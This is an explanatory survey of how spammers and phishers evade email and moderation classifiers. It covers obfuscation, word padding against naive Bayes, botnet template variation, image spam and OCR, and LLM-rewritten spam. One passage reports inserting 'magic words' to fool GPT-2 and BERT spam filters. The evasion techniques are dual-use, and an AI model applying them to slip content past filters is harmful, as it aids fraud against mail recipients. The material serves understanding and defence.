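# How spammers, fraudsters and moderated users get past classifiers in practice

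## What do these classifiers do, and what does norm-bounded research assume about their attackers?

A classifier is a program that scores an input and assigns it to a class. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from wanted mail, banks use them to detect fraudulent payments, and social networks use them to find posts that break their rules. In each case, some people profit from the classifier's mistakes. The survey *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2006) includes this conflict in its definition of spam, which is unwanted communication sent to an indiscriminate target "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery".

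Academic researchers study a more abstract version of the contest. They use the term "adversarial example" for an input designed to make a classifier err. Two groups showed in 2004 that such inputs could defeat simple spam filters, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). Since 2013, however, research has concentrated on image classifiers and on attackers who may change a picture's pixels only slightly.

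### From score to action

Most filters start by computing a score. Cormack uses the term "soft classifier" for a program that estimates how likely a message is to be spam. Comparing its score with a fixed threshold turns it into a "hard classifier", which outputs yes or no. The score can draw on the words of the message, hand-written rules, earlier messages, user complaints, and blocklists, which are shared lists of senders and addresses with a record of abuse.

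Exchange, Microsoft's mail server software, gives messages a "spam confidence level", with 9 as the worst score. In an example from Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds*, an administrator sets the junk-folder threshold at 4, so a message scoring 5 goes to the junk folder and one scoring 4 goes to the inbox. A spammer whose message scores 5 can therefore reach the inbox by lowering the score one point, even if the message still looks suspicious. The administrator can set separate thresholds for quarantining, rejecting and deleting mail.

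Services act on a classifier's verdict in different ways. By default, Microsoft's cloud mail service moves spam to the junk folder but quarantines phishing, meaning mail that impersonates someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money. On social networks, classifiers determine whether a post stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer, as the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes.

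A threshold low enough to catch all spam would also flag some wanted messages, because some of them look like spam. A false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a bad one that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Cormack reports that for typical spam filters, a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one at least 999 times in 1,000. Even with such good separation, the two groups' scores overlap, and any threshold within the overlap produces both kinds of error.

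The errors also differ in how much harm they do. Cormack thinks missing a spam message is usually a nuisance, except with viruses and phishing. Losing a legitimate message, such as a spouse's note to "come home right away", can do real harm. He also warns against treating such losses as a simple percentage, since they are rare and their consequences vary enormously.

Product testers build this asymmetry into their marks. Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security software, ran 11 email filters against 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones in May 2026. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, give the formula:

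final score = spam catch rate − 5 × weighted false positive rate

The weighting counts a blocked newsletter one-fifth as much as a blocked ordinary email. The free version of the Rspamd filter caught 68.0% of the spam and blocked 39 legitimate messages, about 3.3% of the legitimate total. Blocking those messages lowered its score by more than 16 points, to 51.6. Eight products won the top award, which requires blocking no legitimate email, and all eight caught at least 99.89% of the spam.

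Those results show how well filters can do against bulk spam, though a sample of 1,177 legitimate messages is small for measuring rare mistakes. A filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 1,000 would have roughly a 30% chance of blocking none in a sample that size.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), hundreds of billions of items were produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of them, and less than 0.1% of them incorrectly. That limit allows up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion items. Meta also estimates its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, by having samples of them reviewed. The trade publication Social Media Today quotes the figures as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, but cautions that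 a company that removes far less content will make fewer wrongful removals. Removing less can also leave more bad posts up.

### A system of layers

An attacker rarely faces just one classifier. Microsoft divides filtering in Defender for Office 365 into four phases, which are fairly representative of how large mail systems work.

The system checks the connection before it examines the message. It refuses mail from IP addresses and domains with a bad reputation, and slows down any address that sends a lot of mail in a short time. Microsoft concedes that attackers now get past these blocks fairly easily, and that the blocks stop less traffic than they used to.

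The next checks are on the sender. Authentication standards let a receiving server confirm that a message comes from the domain it names. Other checks test whether an account's behaviour has suddenly changed in a way that suggests hijacking, or whether an apparent colleague is a stranger using a similar name.

The system examines the content only in the third phase. It scans attachments for known malware, runs machine-learning models over the text and links, and opens suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can do no damage.

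The fourth phase takes place after delivery. The system can check a link again when the recipient clicks on it, and can remove a message from mailboxes if later evidence counts against it. Recipients can report bad messages that got through and legitimate ones that were flagged. Microsoft notes that a human analyst's judgement can set a message's spam score.

Google describes a similar mixture for Gmail. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists internet addresses, domains, authentication and user feedback among the signals. It also gives Google's own figure that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but does not explain how Google measured this.

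Layers help because a trick that gets past one may fail against another. Rewording a message, for example, does not improve the sender's bad reputation, and using a new address does not hide a known malicious file. But a layer can also make a malicious message look legitimate. In one phishing email from the 2026 Virus Bulletin test, the sender appeared to have hijacked a real company's Microsoft 365 account. The message passed all three standard authentication checks and received a spam confidence level of 1. Its text was a short, ordinary request to process a purchase order, and the harmful link was inside an attached Word document. Răileanu and Luca point out that a filter focused on the body of the email would have found little that was suspicious.

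Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, attacked machine-learning systems that were deployed to millions of users and whose workings they could fully access. Many of the weaknesses they found came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have removed them. Even with full access, the attacks seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so a system that detects repeated failures has a chance to block the attacker.

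### The norm-bounded attack

The research on small changes usually sets the surrounding system aside and studies a single model. Its standard problem is to find

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale photograph. The label y is the correct answer, such as "cat". The attacker picks δ, a list of changes of the same length as x, so that x + δ is the altered input. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is when the correct answer is y. "Arg max" means the δ that makes this loss as large as possible. The condition on the right limits the size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ, to at most a fixed value ε, the attacker's budget.

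A norm is a rule for measuring that size, and the subscript p identifies the rule. Three norms are common, and they can give very different results. An invented example compares two ways of changing a picture of 10,000 pixels with grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel shifts by 4 levels | One pixel shifts by 200 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels changed | 10,000 | 1 |
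| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 400 | 200 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any pixel | 4 | 200 |

With an ℓ∞ budget of 4, the attacker may change every pixel in the picture, but only slightly. An ℓ0 budget of 1 limits the attacker to a single pixel, which may go from black to white. (Strictly speaking, ℓ0 is a count, but researchers call it a norm.)

Changing each pixel by four grey levels can be enough to change a classifier's answer. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Our picture scores +10. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by four levels and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by four. Each change lowers the total by only 0.004, but there are 10,000 of them, so the total falls by 40, to −30. The classifier no longer answers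 "cat", though a person would struggle to see any difference.

Neural networks are not this simple, but attackers can exploit them in a similar way. They compute the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of this kind, while projected gradient descent takes many small ones and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

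Researchers then report robust accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within the budget. They usually estimate it by running particular attacks, but if those attacks fail, a different one might still succeed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites three studies that together showed 18 proposed defences to be weaker than first reported.

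Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences against small changes and found that in nearly all of them the attacker starts from an input drawn at random from the same data as the test set. The attacker cannot choose a more convenient input, and wins if the altered version gets a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, one particular wrong label. The defender usually moves first and needs a model that withstands any change within the budget. Many papers use the norm as a rough measure of what people would notice, on the assumption that the attacker needs to stay unnoticed. A tight budget also saves relabelling the pictures, because an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

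### What the attacker knows

Researchers specify how much the attacker knows about the model separately from the formula. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and internal parameters, and can compute gradients directly. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and says its main use is to test a system against the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the classifier's internals but can usually submit inputs and observe the responses. If the response includes a confidence score, the attacker can tell whether a small change helped. If it gives only the final label, the attacker has to search for where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its internals, and try the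 results on the real target, since inputs that fool one model often fool others. Intermediate cases, such as when the attacker knows the design but not the parameters, are called grey-box attacks.

A spammer usually has close to black-box access to the filter, but Cormack observes that the spammer can learn something about it when a mail server accepts a message. Some spam may be sent only to get this information.

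### One picture and one message

The altered cat can be compared with an invented spam example. A seller of fake watches emails "Luxury replica watches, 80% off, order today" with a link to a shop, and the filter sends it to junk. The seller then tries "Still need a present for Dad? My cousin's shop has something he would wear daily", with the same link.

The two texts have no word in common. If we represent each message as a list of which dictionary words it contains, 22 entries change, although the original had only seven words. A word is either present or absent, so text has no equivalent of a change of four grey levels. NIST names this as a main difficulty in adapting image methods to language, along with the need to preserve the text's meaning. Norms do have a place in spam research. Gilmer and colleagues mention an earlier study that limited the number of changes and gave a realistic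 reason for the limit. But the watch seller has no such limit and no particular reason to stay close to the first draft.

The seller does need to keep the payload, the part of the input that must survive for the attack to be worth making. In this case, that is the offer and a way to reach the shop. Cormack's examples of payloads include advertising, bait for a fraud, promotion of a cause and malicious software. For a card thief, the payload is the purchase on the stolen card, and for a moderated user, it is the message meant for followers. Gilmer and colleagues describe such attackers as free to produce any input that delivers the payload, and they question whether the norm-bounded rules match any real security threat.

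A payload can also reveal that a message is spam. The seller can change every word of the pitch but must still give buyers a way to reach the shop, such as a link, a telephone number or a name to search for. Cormack notes that a filter can look for this contact information.

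## How have email spammers rewritten their messages to pass text filters?

The watch seller's email has to get past a filter and still make sense to a buyer. Obfuscation changes how text is written, encoded or displayed so that software misreads it but people still understand it.

At first spammers had little need to rewrite their messages. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007), in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*, recall that Microsoft trained an early filter on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam throughout. As more services installed filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add. By 2007 Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label messages so that it could retrain its filters quickly.

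### Disguising the words

The simplest text filters look for particular words. SpamAssassin, a free mail filter, has hundreds of rules that check for telltale words and formatting. Each matching rule changes a message's score, and administrators usually treat messages that score above 5 as spam.

A spammer who misspells "Viagra" escapes a rule that looks for the correct spelling, and buyers still know what is being sold. Filter developers can respond by listing the misspellings. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* quotes a rule that matches "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra". Once listed, a misspelling is probably stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because patients and doctors write "Viagra" too.

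Spammers can also replace letters with look-alike characters, which can get a word past a filter without a visible misspelling. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different numerical code, so a program that compares codes finds no match.

Other disguises rely on HTML, the formatting language of web pages and many emails. A spammer can insert an invisible comment in the middle of "free", so that the recipient still sees the whole word but a filter that reads the source finds "fr" and "ee". A spammer can also replace a letter with its numerical code, which the mail program turns back into the letter. Early filters on mail servers often missed both tricks because interpreting complex HTML in every message took too much computing time.

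Spammers watched which of these tricks worked. In 2003, according to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail used numerical codes for ordinary letters. Legitimate senders rarely use these codes, so their presence was good evidence of spam. Hotmail and others began to detect them, and by 2004 the share of spam using them had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, word-splitting rose from 7% to 15% of Hotmail's spam. It has many variants, some of them hard to detect.

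Some researchers tried filters that do not divide messages into words. A compression-based filter builds one statistical model of spam and another of good mail, then checks which one compresses a new message better. Because it works on the raw stream of data, breaking up a word has little effect on it. Such filters beat the usual learning methods in trials that Cormack coordinated. But they were large and could contain pieces of real people's email, so they were awkward for a company to share among its users.

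### Adding innocent words

A spammer can also leave the suspicious words alone and add others that count in the message's favour. The trick is easiest to follow with naive Bayes, one of the earliest learning methods in spam filtering. The filter starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word:

odds of spam = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

rᵢ = (share of spam containing word i) ÷ (share of legitimate mail containing word i)

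A word with a ratio above 1 raises the odds that a message is spam, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers them. The probability of spam is the final odds ÷ (1 + the final odds).

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1, and the filter blocks any message with a spam probability above 90%. The percentages below are invented. The first three words come from the watch seller's offer, and the last four are padding.

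| Word | In spam | In legitimate mail | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| replica | 4% | 0.1% | 40 | 40 | 97.6% |
| watches | 3% | 0.3% | 10 | 400 | 99.8% |
| order | 20% | 10% | 2 | 800 | 99.9% |
| meeting | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1 | 80 | 98.8% |
| attached | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 16 | 94.1% |
| Tuesday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 3.2 | 76.2% |
| agenda | 0.2% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.32 | 24.2% |

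The message scores 99.9% with only the offer, and the filter blocks it. Adding the four extra words lowers the score to 24.2%, and the message reaches the inbox with the offer unchanged. If those words were not enough, the seller could add a hundred more.

The method is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, and spammers exploit this by padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail. In real office mail, "meeting", "agenda" and "Tuesday" often appear together, so finding all three is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one, but the filter counts each word in full.

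Spammers often hide the padding they add to get past filters, because it would confuse potential buyers. They set the text in the background colour, shrink it until it is invisible, or tell the mail program not to display it. A filter has to work out what the recipient will see to ignore the hidden text.

Retraining the filter on padded spam also helps. With enough of it in the training data, "agenda" might appear in 2% of spam as well as 2% of legitimate mail. Its ratio would then be 1, and adding it to spam would have no effect. But the filter could no longer use the word as a sign of legitimate mail, so a real meeting invitation would be slightly more likely to go to the junk folder.

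Padding can fool language models too. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports tests of filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two language models from the late 2010s. The GPT-2 filter correctly classified 98.4% of messages in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers identified 11 "magic words" from that collection and 23 from another, and inserted them into spam. When the words were at the very start of a message, the filters flagged no spam. The effect declined gradually as the researchers moved the words further down. Both models are small by current standards, and the researchers had access to the datasets when they chose the words, an advantage that a spammer facing Gmail does not have.

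### Making every copy different

Email services also block messages that closely resemble known spam, which they collect from user complaints and from trap accounts that should receive no legitimate mail. A spammer who finds one wording that gets past the learned filter therefore cannot send the same message to hundreds of millions of people. The spammer has to make each copy different while still getting it past the filter.

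Spammers used botnets, networks of infected computers under one operator's control, to rewrite their messages. For *On the Spam Campaign Trail*, Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm by running 16 copies of its software on machines they controlled, from late December 2007 to early February 2008. Storm's operator sent each infected computer, or bot, a template, a list of about 1,000 addresses and a set of dictionaries. Commands in the template made the bot pick a random sender's name, insert a different link, generate a plausible date or imitate the message identifiers of ordinary mail software. One command produced hidden text, though the researchers never saw it used.

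Researchers studying one spam operation counted more than 170,000 templates, about 22,000 of them distinct. Because there were far more templates than campaigns, they inferred that the operator was constantly adjusting the text to get past filters. One set of instructions went to only four addresses, all at large email providers, and a revised version went to the same four a few hours later. The researchers suspect that these were the operator's own accounts, used to test whether new messages would get through. Spammers also opened accounts at Hotmail and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. Some kept checking those accounts during the real mailing.

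### Which devices survived?

Spam archives show how the use of these tricks changed over time. Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, ran SpamAssassin's rules over one such archive and tracked the share of each month's spam that matched each rule. They described a technique as extinct if its share fell to or near zero, and as co-existing if spammers kept using it even though filters could detect it. Of 495 rules, 48% showed extinction, 13% showed co-existence, and the other 39% fluctuated or showed a mixture of trends.

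Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* (2008) repeated Pu and Webb's analysis on 169,274 messages that had reached mail servers in South Africa. It classed 51% of techniques as extinct, 31% as co-existing and 18% as mixed. The two studies agree on extinction, but they are hard to compare. Irwin and Friedman had less than a tenth as many messages per month, and used a newer SpamAssassin that kept fewer than half of the older version's rules. Pu and Webb had not published their exact method, so Irwin and Friedman had to use their own definitions. These could also count a rule as extinct if it had hardly ever matched anything, so the 51% figure does not mean that spammers abandoned half of their tricks.

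Calais Guerra and colleagues ran six releases of the SpamAssassin filter, from 2002 to 2009, over 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Most techniques became rarer after a release began to detect them. Messages with an invalid date fell from 23% of spam to 4%, and those with a subject line all in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. A few became more common, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

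Spammers do change their habits in response to new rules, as the Hotmail figures show, but part of the decline would have happened even if they had ignored SpamAssassin. Its developers write rules for whatever techniques are common at the time, and some of those would have gone out of fashion anyway. Tricks that disguised words with HTML also began to decline at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's first rules against them appeared in a release of June 2004. Other filters may have targeted these tricks earlier.

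Many spammers did not adapt. About a fifth of the spam at the end of the period belonged to a group that even old filter releases mostly caught. Calais Guerra and colleagues think these messages used words such as "Viagra" without disguise. They suggest that the senders relied on outdated software or still believed the old methods worked.

*A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu) has the longest data series, covering 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013. The share of messages containing HTML peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, then fell sharply. The share containing links rose steeply after 2011, and Wang, Irani and Pu suggest that shortened and hidden links had become a good way past filters. An extended version, *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014), found that many of the links led to legitimate sites such as Facebook and Google. Like innocent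 words, these links make the message look more ordinary, and the filter has to check every link to find the bad one.

This study and the one by Calais Guerra and colleagues are not independent, because both used an archive that Bruce Guenter collected through trap addresses. Quirks in how he collected it can also look like trends. For example, much of a surge in 2006 came from a single trap that accepted mail for any address at its domain.

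Spammers may have been rotating through techniques without making any lasting progress against filters. In tests by Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, filters did about equally well on old and new spam, which suggests that spam was not getting harder to recognise. Yet a filter trained on recent spam did much better than one trained on mail even a few weeks old, and some new defences at Hotmail lost their effect within a week. Nick Feamster of Georgia Tech was more certain that spammers were ahead. He argued in 2006 that content filters were losing because spammers could change their text more easily than researchers could build filters, and he recommended looking at network behaviour instead. The best products' results in Virus Bulletin's 2026 test fit the idea of rotation better than Feamster's view, although those products also use information about the sender and the network.

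### Inside the Cutwail botnet

The best evidence of how much spam arrived comes from the spammers' own records, since an archive shows only what they sent. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained a large set of these records from Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009.

The researchers found 30 of Cutwail's control servers by the distinctive way its software communicated. In August 2010 they sent evidence to the hosting companies, which shut down more than 20 of the servers. Some of the companies gave the researchers access to 13 control servers and 3 servers that the botnet's developers used. These 16 servers held 2.35 terabytes of data, including Cutwail's source code, a manual, billions of email addresses and detailed delivery statistics.

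Since June 2009, the bots had made 1,708 billion attempts to deliver a message. Receiving mail servers had accepted 517 billion, or about 30%. The true totals were higher, because the researchers had only half to two-thirds of the active control servers. People saw far fewer messages than the servers accepted, since a filter can still send an accepted message to the junk folder.

Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the delivery failures and blocklists 16.9%. Most of the rest were connection problems and other technical errors. Only 3.5% came with a notice that the receiving server had identified the content as spam. That figure is a poor measure of how well text filters worked, because filters can junk a message without notifying the sender.

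The owners of the Cutwail botnet rented it to other spammers, who wrote their message templates in a web interface. As with Storm, a template could contain commands that made each copy of the message different. The system then ran the template through its own copy of SpamAssassin, and the customer could keep changing the text until it passed. Academic researchers would call that copy of SpamAssassin a substitute model. Spammers could test against it as often as they liked without any email provider seeing the failures. It was less useful for predicting whether a message would get past Gmail or Hotmail, which had their own filters.

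The bots also had to stay off blocklists. Each one regularly looked itself up on several of them and reported the result. The researchers could therefore measure how long a bot lasted after coming online before at least one list named it:

| Time online | Share of bots on a blocklist |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12.8% |
| 2 hours | 29.6% |
| 3 hours | 46.4% |
| 6 hours | 75.3% |
| About 18 hours | 90% |

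An average of about 121,000 internet addresses were active each day, so the botnet could keep sending while the lists caught up.

Some of the botnet's customers did far better than others. One used more than 2.2 million bot addresses to send 98 billion messages, and another used about 57,000 to send 155 billion. Stone-Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difference to address lists. The most successful customers had lists of valid addresses that no other customer was using, while the one with the most bots seemed to rely on the lists that came with the software.

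*The Tricks of the Trade*, by Iedemska, Stringhini and colleagues, later examined Cutwail's manual and the records of 17 customers. The manual recommended text that looked like a friendly personal message, and short mailings that would give filters less time to react. Several of the formulas it used to support its advice were wrong. Excluding invalid addresses, the researchers compared the tenth of mailings with the highest delivery rates to the tenth with the lowest. The setting that differed most between the two groups was how often a bot retried after a network error or timeout. The length of a mailing made no visible difference. "Delivery" here again means acceptance by a mail server, so the comparison cannot show whether friendly wording or a short mailing helped against later filters.

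### What Spamdot's prices say about filters

Stone-Gross and colleagues also obtained a complete copy of Spamdot.biz, a private forum where several of Cutwail's operators did business. It had 1,929 members, and new members needed recommendations from existing ones. Members vouched for one another's goods and moderators banned cheats, so the researchers believe the advertised prices were mostly genuine.

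| Product | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One million email addresses | $25–50 |
| Malware installed on 1,000 computers in Asia | $13 |
| The same in Europe | $35 |
| The same in the United States | $125 |
| Sending one million messages | $100–500 |
| One month's use of a botnet that can send 100 million messages a day | $10,000 |

The researchers estimate from these prices that Cutwail's operators had made between $1.7 million and $4.2 million since June 2009. Bots not yet on any blocklist cost extra. Spammers also paid more for American computers, which seems to have been a poor investment, since Iedemska and colleagues found that failed mailings used more of them than successful ones did.

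Addresses at free webmail services such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo sold for roughly half the normal price. Stone-Gross and colleagues think this is probably because these services had better filters, so fewer messages got through. But filters may not explain the whole discount. According to Cutwail's manual, paid accounts were also better because their owners were more likely to use them and check their mail.

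### Obfuscation in recent phishing

Spammers still use the old tricks. Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, inspected 386 phishing emails that people reported in 2024 to Signal Spam, a French organisation. Analysts compared the source of each message with what the recipient would see. The most common trick was putting the text in an image, at 47%. The researchers also ran every email through a 2025 version of SpamAssassin and estimated how its score varied with each trick, holding the others constant.

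| Device | Share of emails | Difference in SpamAssassin score |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 encoding | 31.2% | 1.9 points lower |
| Invalid HTML | 28.8% | 2.2 points higher |
| Harmless plain-text version beside the real one | 21.0% | No clear difference |
| Hidden meaningful text | 15.3% | No clear difference |
| Long hidden random strings | 15.1% | No clear difference |
| Words split by HTML tags | 4.2% | No clear difference |
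| Look-alike characters | 0.3% (one email) | No clear difference |

(The published coefficients are half as large, because the researchers coded a device as +1 when present and −1 when absent.)

Base64 writes data as a string of ordinary letters, digits and symbols, which mail programs decode automatically. It has many legitimate uses, so a filter cannot treat it as proof of spam, whereas Hotmail could treat encoded letters as proof. A difference of 1.9 points is large when the usual threshold is 5. Spammers may have used invalid HTML to confuse the software that reads a message, but this seems to have backfired, at least with SpamAssassin.

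The third technique uses a standard feature of email that lets a message contain both a formatted version and a plain-text version. The recipient's program normally shows the formatted one, so phishers put the scam there and harmless text in the plain-text version, in case a filter reads only the plain text.

The hidden meaningful text is a modern form of innocent-word padding. Phishers copied it from news articles, Wikipedia and ordinary transaction emails. Dalmiere and colleagues suspect that it is meant to outweigh the malicious content in filters that learn from text. Their data do not show that it worked. They estimated that it raised the SpamAssassin spam score, but the margin of error ranged from a modest decrease to a large increase. SpamAssassin also relies heavily on hand-written rules, so this was a weak test of padding aimed at learned filters.

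Word-splitting's 4.2% share is well below the 15% that Hotmail saw in 2004, but this doesn't establish a decline, because the first sample is phishing reported in France and the second is all spam sent to one provider. Reported messages are also likely to have got past their recipients' filters, so the study may overstate how often phishers use these tricks.

### Are language models evading filters or polishing prose?

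Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, spammers have had a tool that can reword a message without misspelling or hiding anything. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, estimate that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of the spam in their dataset. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

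TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* explains how researchers arrived at that figure. They trained a detector using spam from before ChatGPT as a benchmark of human writing, then applied it to malicious emails from early 2022 to April 2025. Such a detector can only judge style, and the emails came from one company's data, so the 51% figure does not measure spam worldwide.

Two of the three partners emphasise different reasons for spammers' use of AI. Lead author Wei Hao says in a Columbia Engineering statement that attackers mainly use it to remove typos and grammatical errors and have not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) also reports more formal language and fewer mistakes, but adds that attackers appear to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences and attract more clicks, which it compares to marketers'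 A/B tests.

The evidence for polishing is stronger than the evidence for testing. The emails have better grammar, which is obviously useful to someone writing in a second language. The evidence for testing consists of several rewordings of the same message. These might be an experiment, but they might equally be a new way to stop filters from matching one copy with the next, as Storm's and Cutwail's templates did. The emails come from the receiving end, so researchers can't tell from them whether a sender ran them through a filter first. With Cutwail, researchers had access to the server and found the copy of SpamAssassin on it.

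Filters can still catch fluent text. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, tested two models without safety restrictions, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. Both wrote coherent phishing emails, but OOPSpam, a commercial detector, caught them. Language models can do better when used specifically to evade filters. In a laboratory test, SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of the spam that a language model had modified, compared with at most 0.4% when the attacker only replaced words from a dictionary.

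That rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million, while Spamdot's members had charged $100 to $500 to send a million messages. At such prices, a bulk spammer would do better to have the model write a few hundred templates and let the bots fill them in. Rewriting every email makes more sense as models get cheaper, and it already makes more sense for a fraudster who sends fewer messages and expects to earn more from each.

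For that kind of attacker, personalisation may be the main attraction. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people in which software searched the web for each person's email address and wrote a message based on what it found. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a human or a model had written the generic version, so better prose alone seems to have added little. Personalised messages also differ from one recipient to the next, which makes them harder for a filter to match, even if the sender only wanted clicks.

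## Why do senders put their message in an image, and what happened when filters learned to read it?

The watch seller could also put the whole offer in a picture and attach it to an almost empty email. Image spam is spam whose message is a picture of text. In the naive Bayes example, the words "replica", "watches" and "order" together multiplied the odds of spam by 800. A text filter doesn't count them when they are pixels in a picture. If the email's only text is the four padding words, the probability of spam falls from 24.2% to 0.04%.

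The security company Kaspersky (2006), which was analysing 300,000 to 500,000 spam messages a day, described putting the message in an image as the leading spam technique of the first half of 2006. The images were in English and advertised medicines, cheap software, Swiss watches and shares to Western readers. Russian spammers had tried the technique in 2004 and then largely stopped developing it.

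### From checksums to character recognition

A filter can recognise a known spam image without reading the text in it. It computes a checksum, a short number derived from the file's data, and looks it up in a list of checksums from earlier spam. But changing one pixel changes the checksum, so spammers had their software add random noise to every copy.

Kaspersky found several newer tricks in early 2006. Some spammers rotated each copy of the image by a random angle. Others cut the image into pieces that the email's HTML put back together, or drew every letter as a separate small image. Kaspersky pointed out that each new trick takes spammers time and money because they have to modify their mailing software, so their continued work on a trick suggests that it gets messages through.

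Filters then began to use optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of text back into text. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) introduced the approach behind BayesOCR, a SpamAssassin plug-in that passes the recovered words to the ordinary text classifier. A simpler plug-in looks for listed keywords and adds 3 points to the message's score if it finds one. A message that scored 2.5 on other tests would then exceed the usual spam threshold of 5. A third plug-in, FuzzyOCR, accepts near matches because OCR often misreads letters.

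Spammers responded by making the text harder for software to recognise. In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) imitated three methods they had found in real spam: speckling the text and background with random colours, shifting letters up and down over a background of random shapes, and breaking letters apart with lines in the background colour. They replaced the pictures in 1,779 spam emails from their own mailboxes with generated ones, obscured by these methods but still readable to a person.

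The keyword plug-in recognised every clean picture. When the distortion was strongest, it recognised none of the speckled or broken text and about 66% of the shifted text. SpamAssassin as a whole, in its best configuration, still caught 75% to 90% of the emails because it could detect them from the rest of the message.

The researchers then tested the filter on the original pictures. The table gives the share of image spam it caught.

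| SpamAssassin's other checks | Without OCR | With OCR |
|---|---|---|
| No learned text classifier or internet checks | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Both | 80.8% | 86.8% |

The text classifier and internet checks such as blocklists together raised the catch rate by 49 points. Adding OCR raised it by only 6 more. Senders had hidden the words of the offer, but the messages still came from suspicious addresses and contained other text that the classifier could use. The experiment did not measure how many legitimate messages the filter blocked, and its spam came from a few researchers' mailboxes, which may not represent spam in general.

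Biggio and colleagues suggested that filters look for signs that a sender had deliberately obscured the text and treat them as evidence of spam, much as Hotmail did with encoded letters. They also suggested running OCR, which took a lot of computing time, only on messages that the other checks had not already identified as spam.

### Why did image spam collapse?

Within months of its peak, image spam had fallen to a small share of all spam. Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) gives the estimates up to May in the table below. Symantec added the June figure a month later, and SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* reports the July figure.

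| Month in 2007 | Image spam as a share of all spam |
|---|---|
| January (peak) | 52% |
| March | 37% |
| April | 27% |
| May | 16% |
| June | 14.5% |
| July | 8% |

IBM (2014) gives a similar account from its own data. Image spam's share was above 40% in the winter of 2006–07, but it had almost disappeared by the summer.

Spam still made up about 65% of email in May and 66% in July, according to Symantec. Some spammers now linked to pictures on the web, including ones they had uploaded to legitimate image-hosting sites. Others put the message in a PDF. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reports Symantec's estimate that PDF spam peaked at nearly 20% of all spam that summer, then fell below 1% by the end of August. IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* shows that image spam then declined as emails containing little more than a link increased.

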